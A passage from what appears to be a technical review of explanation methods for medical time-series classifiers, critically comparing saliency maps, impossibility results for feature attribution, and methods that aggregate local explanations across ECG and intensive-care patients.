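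Some properties of a signal have no position in time. In *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance* (2023), Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi simulated series whose class depended either on a particular stretch or on a hidden property, such as the dominant frequency or the trend. They applied integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and LIME to LSTMs and convolutional networks, and report that the methods fail systematically when the class depends on a hidden property. This matters in medicine because some clinical measures, such as heart rate, are frequencies. A map that highlighted every heartbeat equally would be reasonable for a model that uses heart rate, but it would look the same for a model that uses the shape of every beat.

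This problem arguably comes from scoring individual cells, and a local explanation can use other units. Kechris and colleagues score frequencies instead of time steps. Mekonnen and colleagues start from local explanations made of events: rises and falls, each with a start, a duration and an average slope, and peaks and troughs, each with a time and a value. Such an explanation can show that a fall beginning around step 40 and lasting about 12 steps mattered, which a map can't.

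The researcher still has to choose the units in advance. None of these four types of event describes the irregular spacing of beats in atrial fibrillation, and a list of frequencies does not describe a raised ST segment. When a map has already narrowed the search to the T wave, it may be simpler to test the wave directly by halving its height without changing its timing and running the model again.

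### Different rules can produce the same map

Two models can also combine the same events differently and still give identical maps. Suppose a patient has low blood pressure and high lactate. One model raises an alarm only if both events occur, while another raises it if either does. As in the earlier alarm examples, Shapley values split the credit evenly, so each event scores 0.5 in both maps.

| Rule | Patient with both events | Patient with low blood pressure only |
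|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Either suffices | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

The difference matters for treatment. If the next patient has only one of the two problems, one model will raise an alarm and the other will not.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. For flexible models such as neural networks, they showed that infinitely many pairs of models get the same scores for a patient but respond differently when one input changes.

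Even models with only one input can have the same attribution score for it but respond differently when it changes. Suppose two models predict risk from lactate alone, and both predict 0.1 at the baseline lactate of 1 and 0.5 at the patient's lactate of 4. Completeness then fixes the lactate score at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for both. In the first model, risk rises steadily with lactate and continues to rise above 4. In the second, it rises to 0.6 at a lactate of 3 and then falls, passing 0.5 at 4. A further rise in lactate would increase the patient's predicted risk in the first model and reduce it in the second. The score cannot show this difference because it depends only on the predictions at the baseline and at the patient's value.

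Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a user of such scores cannot in general predict how the model responds to a change better than by random guessing. This is a worst-case result, and a trained medical model may not be one of the bad cases. However, they also found failures on average, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. The result does not apply to linear models. It also does not rule out using the plain gradient for questions about very small changes, since the gradient is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline.

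The theorem concerns what one map reveals, but a hospital has many, and the variation across them contains information that no single map has. The two alarm rules differ for patients with only low blood pressure, as the table shows. In the lactate example, a patient with a lactate of 3 would score 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 in the second model, more than the patient with a lactate of 4, so plotting scores against lactate would reveal the fall.

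Averaging loses much of this information. Suppose that a third of patients have both events, a third have only low blood pressure and a third only high lactate. The average score of each event is then 0.5 if either event suffices and about 0.17 if both are needed. But if every patient has both events, the average is 0.5 under either rule. The average therefore depends on how common each combination is as well as on the model.

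Keeping the maps separate is not always enough. If low blood pressure and high lactate always occur together in a hospital's records, no real patient can be used to separate the rules. There are also over a million possible combinations of 20 events. A researcher can create the missing cases by editing records and running the model on them. This is close to Bilodeau and colleagues' recommendation to define the question precisely and then query the model repeatedly. But the answer then comes from the queries, and the maps at most help the researcher choose which ones to try.

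### The same pattern can matter in opposite ways

A heart rate of 140 is alarming in a patient at rest but normal in one on a treadmill. If a model has learned this, the high rate might score +0.4 in a resting patient and −0.4 in an exercising one, where it is evidence that the heart is responding as it should. With equal numbers of each, the scores average to zero, and heart rate appears not to matter.

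*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses two kinds of average to decide which parts of a dataset to keep. The first averages the signed scores and then takes the absolute value, which is meant to play down inputs whose effects differ in direction. The second takes absolute values before averaging, which identifies the most active inputs. In the heart-rate example, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Comparing the two shows that the effects differ in direction, but not which patients have which effect.

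If we know that exercise is what matters, we can easily fix this by averaging the two groups separately. It is harder when the model's behaviour depends on something nobody thought to record.

#### CoLaX

Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026), in *CoLaX*, developed a method for patterns whose importance depends on the rest of the series. It learns the relevant context from the data, so nobody has to name it in advance. CoLaX builds on an earlier method by Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ShapeX*, which learns a few typical short patterns, finds where they occur in a series, and calculates a Shapley value for each matching segment instead of each time step. CoLaX changes how the segments are chosen:

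1. **Match the patterns.** The program slides each learned pattern along the series and records how strongly it matches at each time step. Call the match of pattern k at time t A(t,k).
2. **Summarise the context.** A transformer condenses the whole series into one vector. Comparing this vector with pattern k gives a weight w_k between 0 and 1, so the same pattern can have a high weight in one series and a low weight in another.
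3. **Add a signal over time.** The program also compares each moment with a small bank of learned context vectors. The strength of the best match, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is c_t.
4. **Select the segments.** The adjusted match is w_k × A(t,k) × (1 + α·c_t), where α is a setting chosen by the user. Stretches where it exceeds a threshold become segments.
5. **Test them on the model.** The program replaces different combinations of segments with straight lines, runs the model that it is explaining, and computes each segment's Shapley value from the changes in the prediction.

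Suppose a pattern matches with a strength of 0.6 in two series, and α·c_t is 0.2 in both. If the pattern's weight is 0.9 in the first series, the adjusted match is 0.6 × 0.9 × 1.2, or about 0.65. If its weight is 0.3 in the second, the adjusted match is about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first occurrence becomes a segment.

The second occurrence then gets a score of zero without any test on the model. This is a weakness because CoLaX learns its patterns and weights from the labelled data, independently of the model it explains. If that model has learned a false clue that CoLaX has not, the map may miss it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

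The tests of CoLaX used transformer classifiers and four artificial datasets from Huang and colleagues. Each series has 800 time steps and contains inserted patterns, or motifs. In two datasets the class depends on the number of motifs, and in the other two on their type. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if the map ranks all the relevant time steps above the others.

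| Dataset | ShapeX | CoLaX | CoLaX with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of motifs, normal height | 0.641 | 0.933 | 0.284 |
| Number of motifs, extra height | 0.811 | 0.977 | 0.785 |
| Type of motif, normal height | 0.610 | 0.723 | 0.660 |
| Type of motif, extra height | 0.679 | 0.920 | 0.819 |

ShapeX was the best of the eight older methods on every dataset. CoLaX improved on it by 30% on average, raising the average AUPRC from 0.69 to 0.89.

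Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to context. Their main evidence is the variant in the last column, which gives each pattern the same weight in every series and has an average AUPRC of only 0.637. But about two-thirds of the difference between this variant and full CoLaX comes from one dataset. The variant also does far worse than ShapeX on that dataset, and ShapeX does not use context either, so something other than the lack of context may have lowered the variant's score. On the other three datasets, context-dependent weights add about 0.12 to AUPRC on average.

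The datasets are also an imperfect test of the idea. Zhang and colleagues describe them as benchmarks in which identical motifs change relevance across contexts. That description fits the number-based datasets, where a motif's meaning depends on how many others there are, better than the type-based ones, where a motif can indicate the same class wherever it occurs. CoLaX improved on ShapeX in both kinds, so better motif detection may explain part of the gain.

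On real ECGs with and without atrial fibrillation, the improvement was much smaller. AUPRC rose 2.5%, from 0.723 to 0.741, and ShapeX did better on separate measures of precision and recall. The reference answers for these ECGs mark regions that medical knowledge suggests are important, so the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

Even where CoLaX works well, its output is a map of one input. Each time step gets the largest absolute Shapley value of any segment that covers it, so the sign is lost. The map would highlight a heart rate of 140 in both the resting patient and the exercising one, without showing that it raised the risk in one and lowered it in the other. The map also doesn't identify the context. A researcher could move towards a global explanation by collecting the weights w_k from many patients and looking for what those with high weights have in common, but Zhang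 and colleagues use the weights only to build and illustrate individual explanations.

### Maps of one patient can disagree

Monitoring systems often analyse a long recording in overlapping windows. If a model uses the last 48 hours and updates its prediction every hour, the blood pressure from one hour appears in 48 windows and gets 48 scores. Anyone averaging scores across patients first has to decide which of these to use.

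Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested how well such scores agree on five single-variable datasets, including ECGs. They placed each series near the start, middle or end of a longer window, and filled the rest of the window and three extra variables with random noise. They trained the networks on all three placements and compared how the maps ranked the cells of the real signal. The table shows the average agreement for the ECGs, measured by Kendall's τ (1 means identical rankings). Feature permutation swaps values between samples, and feature ablation is a form of occlusion.

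| Network | Feature permutation | Feature ablation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Convolutional network | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Transformer | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

For both the convolutional network and the transformer, maps of the same ECG had little in common across placements. The LSTM's maps agreed well, but Balestra and colleagues found that this was because they gave high scores mainly to the last time steps. Only 17 to 34% of the top-scored cells lay in the real ECG. A random ranking would have put about 15% there, since the ECG filled about 15% of the grid.

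The same measurement can correctly receive different scores in different windows. A blood pressure of 90, for example, may matter more once the next six hours show it falling further. Balestra and colleagues accept that context can change the absolute scores and therefore compare only rankings, but context can legitimately change rankings too. Their experiment partly avoids this problem because the surrounding data were pure noise and contained no new information about the patient. But a network may still process a signal differently near the end of a window, and faithful maps should then differ. The ranking also includes cells with scores close to zero, whose order may be arbitrary. The experiment shows that the maps were unstable, but not whether the method or the network was responsible.

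Whether averaging helps depends on the source of the disagreement. Averaging over more windows and patients reduces random errors, but a systematic bias toward the last time steps would remain clearly visible in the average, however many patients were included.

### Why averaging works better on tables

In a table with one row per patient, the average score for the creatinine column describes creatinine, because the column holds the same measurement for everyone. But sample 2,317 of an ECG may be the peak of a QRS complex in one patient and a flat stretch in the next, so its average score across patients mixes different parts of the waveform and doesn't describe any one of them.

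Tables also make it easier to see what mattered to the model. A researcher can plot each patient's score for creatinine against the creatinine value itself. If the scores are near zero up to a value of 1.2 and rise after that, the plot gives a good initial idea of the model's rule. The same plot for sample 2,317 of a waveform would relate the scores to a voltage, which is hard to interpret without the surrounding wave.

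Di Martino and Delmastro list the ability to aggregate local explanations into global ones as an advantage of SHAP, and they consider the results more reliable than those of most other input-scoring methods. They are more cautious about LIME because its separate local approximations can make the averaged scores vary widely.

But using tabular data removes only some of the difficulties. The rules "both needed" and "either suffices" still give identical scores for a patient with both events, and effects of +0.4 and −0.4 still cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues included tabular data in the experiments where complete and linear methods failed.

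Researchers can turn a time series into a table by calculating features such as the average heart rate or the lowest blood pressure of the day. Each column then has the same meaning in every row. But a network that takes the raw series as input does not have these columns, so scoring them requires either a different model or an extra step that translates changes in the features into changes in the signal.

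### Logic and data

Two of the five premises are matters of logic. A grid with one score per cell cannot record whether height, slope or duration mattered. If two rules give the same Shapley values for a patient, a reader cannot tell from those values which rule the model uses. Calculating the scores more accurately would not solve either problem. Examining more patients can help distinguish the rules, but only if those patients have different combinations of events.

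The premise about context is partly empirical. Opposite effects cancel by arithmetic, but whether and how often a model has them depends on the model and its patients.

Positions correspond across aligned heartbeats, but not across full recordings with occasional abnormal beats. Whether the maps of overlapping windows agree may depend on the combination of network and saliency method. A hospital can check this agreement on its own data.

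Averaging may therefore give a usable picture of which waves matter to a model that classifies single, aligned heartbeats, provided that their effects have a consistent direction. It is a poor choice for rhythm disorders and for most intensive-care records. It may still be possible to learn about a model from many local explanations, but not by treating the same cell in different patients as the same thing. A better method must compare similar patterns wherever they occur, keep the direction of their effects, and record what else was present.

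## Methods that combine local explanations across patients

To combine explanations from many patients, researchers need units that mean the same thing in each patient. Averages of raw maps blur because the same time step usually means different things in different patients. The waves of a heartbeat are comparable across patients, and researchers have also tried events, such as rises and peaks, and short shapes that recur across series. The choice of unit determines which kinds of series a method can handle and which properties of the signal the summary omits.

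### Aligning heartbeats

Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, combined saliency maps across the patients in PTB-XL. They trained two convolutional networks on 23 diagnostic labels: LeNet, a small network with three convolutional layers, and XResNet, a much deeper one. Both had an average AUROC of about 0.93. The maps then went through four steps:

1. **Label the waves.** A separate network estimates the probability that each ECG sample belongs to each of 24 parts of the heartbeat, such as the peak of the P wave.
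2. **Cut out the beats.** A program finds each R peak, the tip of the R wave, and keeps the signal from 300 milliseconds before it to 500 milliseconds after it.
3. **Average within each part.** For every lead, the relevance of a part is the average relevance of the samples, weighted by their probability of belonging to that part.
4. **Average across patients.** For each diagnosis, the researchers combine the 100 ECGs to which the network gives the highest probability.

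Suppose three samples have relevance scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6, and their probabilities of belonging to the T wave are 0, 0.5 and 1. The relevance of the T wave is then (0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6) / 1.5, or about 0.67. Every patient gets a grid of 12 leads by 24 parts, and each cell has the same meaning for all patients.

#### A check with known answers

Wagner and colleagues first tested which saliency method to use. They trained both networks to predict the height of the P, R or T wave in each lead, instead of a diagnosis. A map for the height of the T wave in lead V1 should highlight the T wave in V1.

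Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM put the most relevance around the R peak even when the network was predicting a different wave. Wagner and colleagues report that only the plain gradient favoured the correct wave in all six tests, although they write in one figure caption that all four methods favoured the QRS complex. They used the plain gradient for the rest of the study.

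The check is useful but not conclusive. A network might use the R peak to find the T wave, in which case a faithful map would highlight both. Four of the six limb leads are also combinations of the other two, so a network can calculate a wave's height in one lead from other leads. A method that works on networks trained to measure waves may not work as well on networks trained to diagnose disease.

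#### Comparison with diagnostic rules

The averaged maps of the two networks were similar, and they partly matched the rules that cardiologists use:

| Diagnosis | Rule | Most relevant parts |
|---|---|---|
| Thickened left ventricle | Height of the R wave in V5 plus depth of the S wave in V1 above 3.5 millivolts | R peaks in V5, V1 and V6 |
| Left bundle branch block (delayed activation of the left ventricle) | QRS complex at least 120 milliseconds wide | R peak in V1 |
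| Earlier heart attack, lower wall | Long, deep Q waves in II, III and aVF | Q waves in II, III, aVF and aVL |
| Earlier heart attack, front wall | No R wave in V1 to V3 | Start of the QRS complex to the R peak in V1 and V2 |

The maps match the rules best for the two kinds of heart attack. For the thickened ventricle, they reflect only half of the rule, since the S wave (the dip after the R peak) receives little relevance. For bundle branch block, the rule is about the width of the QRS complex, which an averaged map cannot show. Wagner and colleagues needed a separate concept-based test to find that both networks use this width.

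The 100 highest-scoring ECGs are the clearest cases, so the averages may not describe how the networks handle borderline patients. Because the researchers used the size of the gradient without its sign, the averages also do not show whether a taller wave would raise or lower the predicted probability.

Aligned maps can also reveal groups of patients. Wagner and colleagues trained a network on five broad classes, one of which was heart attack, and clustered the maps of 702 front-wall and 1,250 lower-wall heart attacks. The clusters matched the true location in 90% of cases, compared with 75% when they clustered the heartbeats and 61% when they clustered the network's internal features. Calling every case lower-wall would have been right 64% of the time. The three clustering figures are best-case results, because the researchers chose the clustering settings that agreed best with the labels.

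The researchers then clustered the maps of one subtype of front-wall heart attack and found a group whose ECGs still had a small R wave. In LeNet's version of this group, 69% of the patients were women, compared with 53% for the subtype as a whole. According to a detailed analysis of ten of these women's ECGs, modern standards would class them as normal variants. The aligned maps therefore led the researchers to a probable labeling problem that would have been hard to notice one map at a time.

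#### Keeping the sign

In *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022) used integrated gradients, which do give signed relevance scores. They explained a convolutional network that another team had trained on more than two million Brazilian ECGs. Their data were 200 recordings with atrial fibrillation, 200 with left bundle branch block and 200 normal ones, all from Chinese hospitals. For each lead, they averaged the heartbeats and their relevance scores within each recording, and then across the recordings in each group.

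The results from healthy patients were the most informative. When the network assessed these patients for atrial fibrillation, their P waves had strongly negative scores, so a visible P wave counted as evidence against the disorder. A map of a patient with atrial fibrillation can hardly show this, because the P wave is missing. A T wave pointing in the same direction as the QRS complex also counted against bundle branch block. But there was little sign that the network had learned another criterion for bundle branch block, the absence of Q waves in the leads on the left side of the chest.

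The R peaks received the highest scores for atrial fibrillation. Since the QRS complex looks much the same with and without the disorder, Bender and colleagues assume that the network was using the irregular spacing of the beats. But integrated gradients tend to give tall waves high scores, as they did in Wagner and colleagues' check. The result for the P wave is more convincing because that wave is small.

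Bender and colleagues also report that the average relevance of a recording rises with the network's output. Integrated gradients always add up to the change in output from the baseline, so this finding is not evidence that the explanations are faithful to the network.

#### What alignment loses

Averaging single beats removes information about rhythm. Both research teams acknowledge this, and it is why Bender and colleagues consider their results more robust for bundle branch block than for atrial fibrillation.

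*Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) keeps two complete heartbeats per recording and stretches or compresses them to 500 time steps, which loses absolute durations. A QRS complex of 120 milliseconds at 60 beats a minute and one of 72 milliseconds at 100 beats a minute would both occupy 30 steps, although only the first meets the rule for bundle branch block. The method also uses only patients whom the model diagnosed correctly, so its averages cannot explain the model's errors.

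Other studies use simpler summaries. *Pediatric Electrocardiogram-Based Deep Learning to Predict Secundum Atrial Septal Defects* averages saliency over the 100 ECGs with the highest predicted risk of a hole between the heart's upper chambers. *Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals* reduces its maps to one number per lead and class, so readers can see which leads mattered but not which waves.

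Alignment can also exclude patients. *Explainable age prediction using a transformer trained on diverse global electrocardiograms* left 17.6% of ECGs out of its analysis because a program could not mark the waves or produced implausible measurements. The excluded ECGs more often had abnormal rhythms or conduction, but the researchers expected little bias because every diagnostic category was still well represented. That expectation is reasonable for a model that predicts age, but the same exclusions would matter more for a model that detects rhythm disorders.

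#### What intensive care would need

Alignment works on an ECG because every beat has an R peak to align on. An intensive-care record describes one course of illness, which does not repeat, so aligning records across patients would require an event that every patient has. Many patients are never ventilated, for example, so aligning on the start of mechanical ventilation would leave them with no corresponding hour. Aligning on the hour of kidney failure would have the same problem for patients whose kidneys never failed.

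A landmark doesn't account for how fast each patient deteriorates. Shock might take two hours to develop in one patient and 20 in another, so the same number of hours before the landmark could correspond to different stages of illness. Someone would have to define and label those stages, and a program would then have to recognise them, as Wagner and colleagues' network recognises waves. Wagner and colleagues describe alignment as hard to achieve outside ECGs.

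### Selecting cases and clustering events

Events can replace landmarks as the common unit. The main example, L2GTX, adapts a method for text and tables called SP-LIME.

#### SP-LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME and then asked which explanations a user should read to understand a whole model. SP-LIME does not average anything. It picks a small number of cases whose explanations together cover the most important features:

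1. Explain every case and put the results in a matrix W, with one row per case and one column per feature. W_ij is the absolute weight of feature j in case i.
2. Compute the importance of each feature: I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij).
3. Pick the case whose features have the highest total importance. Then pick the case that adds the most importance from features not yet covered, and repeat until the user's budget runs out.

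Finding the best selection is computationally hard, but this greedy procedure always achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME with two text classifiers that separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One relied on accidental clues such as words in the message headers, and its accuracy fell from 94.0% on the original test data to 57.3% on new websites. The other, a cleaned-up version, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. In each version of the experiment, 100 people without expertise in machine learning saw explanations from both classifiers and guessed which would work better in the real world. They were right more often when SP-LIME chose the examples than when the examples were random.

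The method works for text because the word "Posting" is the same feature in every document. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that images would require a way to compare regions across different pictures. They left that problem open, and it also applies to time series.

#### LOMATCE and L2GTX

Mekonnen and colleagues use events as the features in their method, L2GTX. It has five steps and starts from a sample of 15 or 30 series per class.

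The first step is to explain the network's output for each series. A method called LOMATCE does this by making many altered copies of the series, replacing random stretches with, for example, zeros or an average. It finds the rises, falls, peaks and troughs in all the copies and clusters similar events of each type. A simple linear model then learns to predict the network's output from the number of events in each cluster, with more weight on copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores of the clusters.

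In the second step, L2GTX merges similar clusters of the same type across patients, since one patient's "early peak" may correspond to another's. The merge percentile controls how many clusters remain. The result is a matrix M, in which M_ij is the importance of event cluster j in case i.

**3. Compute global importance.** As in SP-LIME, I_j = √(Σ_i |M_ij|).

**4. Pick cases.** The greedy procedure selects cases that cover the most important clusters. A case covers a cluster only if M_ij is positive.

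**5. Summarise the events.** L2GTX reports the average start and duration of rises and falls, and the average time and value of peaks and troughs, each with a standard deviation.

Here is an invented matrix for four ECGs:

| | Peak | Rise | Trough | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Case B | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case C | 0 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Case D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.31 |
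| Sum of absolute values | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Importance I_j | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With a budget of two, L2GTX first picks case A, which covers the peak and the rise for a total of 1.8. It then picks case C, which adds 0.6 for the trough, while B and D would add nothing.

The fall has the second-highest importance, but no selected case covers it because all its scores are negative. Under the published formulas, an event that always counts against a class drops out of that class's summary. SP-LIME avoids this by using absolute weights in both steps. The most revealing finding in Bender and colleagues' study, the effect of a visible P wave, also involved an event that counts against a class.

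#### When the same event happens at different times

L2GTX can handle only limited differences in timing because it clusters events partly by when they occur. If the same kind of decrease begins at step 5 in one patient and step 40 in another, L2GTX may cluster the two separately, as different patterns. If it merges them, the summary gives an average start of 22.5 ± 17.5, although neither decrease began near step 22. The method therefore suits series that are already roughly aligned.

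The summary also omits the slope of rises and falls, even though LOMATCE records it. Because the linear model adds up event counts, it cannot express a rule that requires both a fall in one place and a peak in another. L2GTX works only on single-variable series, so it cannot yet explain an ordinary intensive-care model.

#### Does local fit measure global faithfulness?

Mekonnen and colleagues tested L2GTX on six datasets, with a convolutional network and a hybrid of a convolutional network and an LSTM. Their measure of "global faithfulness" is the average R² of the linear models for the selected cases. An R² of 1 means that the linear model reproduces all the variation in the network's output across the altered copies, and 0 means that it does no better than a constant guess. The table gives the results for the highest merge percentile, which leaves the fewest clusters:

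| Dataset | Time steps | Convolutional network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 (single heartbeats) | 96 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GunPoint (hand movements) | 150 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Coffee (light spectra of beans) | 286 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| FordA (engine noise) | 500 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| FordB (noisier engine recordings) | 500 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| CBF (artificial shapes) | 128 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Mekonnen and colleagues tried four merge percentiles, and no score changed by more than 0.05 across them. They conclude that L2GTX can compress the explanations without losing faithfulness.

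That conclusion does not follow, because L2GTX fits the linear models before it merges anything. Merging can affect the score only by changing which cases the greedy procedure selects. If a programming error in step 5 relabelled every rise as a fall, the summary would be wrong but the score would be the same. The score measures how well LOMATCE explains individual predictions, and even for those, a score of 0.50 leaves half the variation unexplained.

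The experiment was also a weak test of case selection. The budget equalled the number of series sampled per class, so L2GTX could discard at most half of the cases in the five datasets with two classes.

The local scores also depend on how LOMATCE alters the series. In earlier tests, reported in *Interpreting Black-Box Time Series Classifiers using Parameterised Event Primitives* (2024), Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio found an average fit of 0.76 on ECG200 when they replaced stretches with zeros and 0.67 when they used averages. On GunPoint, the figures were 0.64 and 0.44. The journal article *LOMATCE* (2025) also compares LOMATCE with three other explanation methods and reports that it was better at finding the critical parts of the signal on some datasets, which supports the local explanations but not the summary.

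A direct test of the summary would use it to predict the network's output on new series, or remove the listed events and measure the change. Mekonnen's 2025 research plan, *Explaining Time Series Classifiers Through Post-Hoc XAI Methods Capturing Temporal Dependencies*, proposed comparing the method with others by the loss of performance. The L2GTX study does not make this comparison. In its two case studies, on heartbeats and coffee, the summaries broadly agree with what experts know about the signals, which is evidence of plausibility.

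### Grouping similar sub-sequences

A cohort explanation describes a group of similar cases or patterns, so it falls between an explanation of one patient and an explanation of the whole model. *Implet* (Meng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) builds such groups from sub-sequences, so a pattern can belong to the same group wherever it occurs.

Their method starts with an ordinary saliency map and looks for stretches with high relevance, which they call implets. The score of a stretch is

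(sum of absolute relevance scores) + 0.1 × (number of time steps)

An implet needs a score of at least 1, a length of at least three steps, and a highly relevant first step. Suppose four consecutive steps have rescaled relevance scores of 1.5, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.9. The stretch scores 3.25 + 0.4 = 3.65, so it counts as one implet despite the low relevance of its third step.

However, the researchers' program must have used some limit beyond the published formula. Under the formula alone, a fifth step with no relevance would raise the score to 3.75, so a program that maximizes the score would always extend the implet to the maximum length, half of the series. But on a dataset of 24-step series, the implets were typically only three steps long.

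Meng and colleagues then cluster the implets, using dynamic time warping to compare both the signal values and the relevance scores. The typical shape at the centre of each cluster serves as the explanation. Including the relevance scores separates stretches of signal that look the same but affect the model differently.

On GunPoint, which records people drawing a replica gun or pointing a finger, each class produced two clusters, one for raising the hand and one for lowering it. Both clusters combined movements from a man and a woman whose curves looked different. Hourly pedestrian counts from Melbourne's Chinatown produced one main cluster for weekdays and one for weekends, both covering roughly 1 to 6 a.m., when crowds are larger on weekends.

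#### Testing the typical shapes

The main experiments used 13 two-class datasets, three of them containing ECGs, and two convolutional networks, one simple and one more powerful. Meng and colleagues replaced each implet with a smooth random curve and measured how much the network's accuracy fell. They compared this with the fall after replacing a random stretch of the same length.

Replacing implets almost always did more damage than replacing random stretches. The difference was smaller for the more powerful network, perhaps because it could still identify the class from the rest of the series. A pattern can distinguish the classes in the data without being the one the network uses. Replacing sub-sequences chosen from the data alone, because they distinguish the classes, often did little more damage than replacing random stretches.

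Meng and colleagues also tested the cluster centres, and this test is the strongest evidence for any of the summaries discussed here. They extracted implets from half of each dataset and clustered them. They then searched the other half for stretches with the same shape as the cluster centres, without using saliency maps. On most datasets, replacing these stretches lowered accuracy almost as much as replacing implets extracted directly from that half. The cluster centres therefore contained information about the network that carried over to new cases.

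The method did poorly on FordA, where the class depends on frequencies that appear throughout the signal, and on Earthquakes, where the class depends on several events. Removing all the implets in a series at once improved the results on Earthquakes, but the simple network still did poorly on FordA. The researchers chose this version of the test after seeing the poor results, so it is weaker evidence than the original test.

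#### What the clusters leave out

Dynamic time warping ignores moderate differences in duration. Meng and colleagues consider this an advantage, because networks often treat a slightly stretched pattern as the same pattern. On an ECG, though, it could put a narrow QRS complex and an abnormally wide one in the same cluster, even though the width is the diagnostic sign.

Clustering also discards most of the context, which Zhang and colleagues designed CoLaX to take into account. The relevance scores in an implet reflect the context indirectly, so a fast heart rate at rest and one during exercise could end up in different clusters, but a reader could not tell from the typical shapes that exercise was the difference.

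Meng and colleagues tested only single-variable series. They suggest extending the method by adding a value and a relevance score for each variable, but in a typical intensive-care record, a cluster would then have to match 31 variables at once. Most of these variables may be irrelevant to the pattern, and Meng and colleagues leave finding and removing the irrelevant ones for future work.

### When the local explanations are wrong

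All these methods carry errors from the local explanations into the summary. Suppose 100 aligned maps each contain a random error of about 0.2 on the QRS complex, plus a constant excess of 0.1. Averaging reduces the random error to about 0.02 but leaves the excess at 0.1, which now looks like a precise finding. Clustering can also make a repeated error look like a typical pattern.

Wagner and colleagues used the wave-height task to test for this kind of error before they combined their maps. They argue that averaging also removes most of the noise in gradients. However, Arends and colleagues found signs that part of a gradient map reflects the shape of the heartbeat rather than the trained network, and averaging would not remove that part. They also found that maps change when researchers retrain a network. This is less of a concern for Wagner and colleagues' main results because two quite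 different networks gave similar averages.

Bender and colleagues compared integrated gradients with four versions of layer-wise relevance propagation and got different maps. Some versions highlighted the R peaks, while another highlighted the waves in between and electrical artefacts. The researchers preferred integrated gradients because they gave the "most distinct results", but distinct results aren't necessarily faithful to the model. They found similar results on PTB-XL, but this doesn't rule out a bias in the method, since one that favours tall waves would do so in both the German patients in PTB-XL and the Chinese patients in the first dataset.

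Mekonnen and colleagues measured the quality of their local explanations but not whether errors carried over into the summary. Only Meng and colleagues tested the summary on new cases by changing the input. They state that their method assumes accurate relevance scores. Implets based on plain gradients worked well, but those based on LIME and Kernel SHAP were worse because the high scores were too scattered to form continuous stretches.

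Researchers could apply the same test to aligned ECG maps. If a network recognises lower-wall heart attacks by the Q waves in leads II, III and aVF, replacing those waves with normal ones in new patients should lower the predicted probability more than similarly large changes to other parts of the heartbeat would.

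## Explanations built from concepts, prototypes and learned dictionaries

Summaries built from saliency maps repeat the maps' errors. Researchers can avoid this by starting from something that all patients share instead of from explanations of single predictions. It might be a medical concept such as "infection", a prototype, which is a typical signal that the network learns during training, or an entry in a dictionary of patterns extracted from the network's internal activity. Concepts require someone to define them, prototypes require the hospital to replace its model, and dictionaries require someone to work out what the entries mean.

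### Concept vectors

At every hour, each layer of a recurrent network represents the patient as a list of numbers, its activations. If the network distinguishes infected patients from others, their activations should differ in a consistent direction. A concept activation vector is an estimate of that direction. The method comes from image classification, where a concept might be "stripes", and Mincu and colleagues adapted it to hospital records:

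1. **Choose examples.** The concept group contains patients who show the concept during a chosen time window. The control group contains similar patients who do not.
2. **Record the activations** of one layer, either at the end of the window, at every hour in it, or as the difference between its start and end.
3. **Fit a linear classifier** that separates the two groups. The vector v has length 1, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and points towards the concept group.
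4. **Check that the layer encodes the concept.** The classifier must clearly outperform classifiers trained on shuffled labels.
5. **Measure presence.** This is the cosine of the angle between v and the change in a patient's activations over, say, the last 24 hours.
6. **Measure influence.** This is the slope of the output along v, or ∇h(a)·v, where a is the activations and h is the part of the network that turns them into a prediction.

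Suppose a layer has two units and the vector for "infection" is (0.8, 0.6). A patient's activations have changed by (3, 4) since yesterday. Presence is (0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4)/5 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. If the gradient of the output is (0.5, −0.1), influence is 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34, so a further step towards "infection" would raise the predicted risk. If the gradient were (0.3, −0.4), presence would still be 0.96, but influence would be 0.24 − 0.24 = 0 and the prediction would not respond to the infection.

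#### A test with known answers

Mincu and colleagues first generated 10,000 time series with ten noisy variables and two concepts. Starting at a random time, each concept added a sine wave to its own five variables and switched on its own label. A three-layer LSTM predicted the labels with 95% accuracy.

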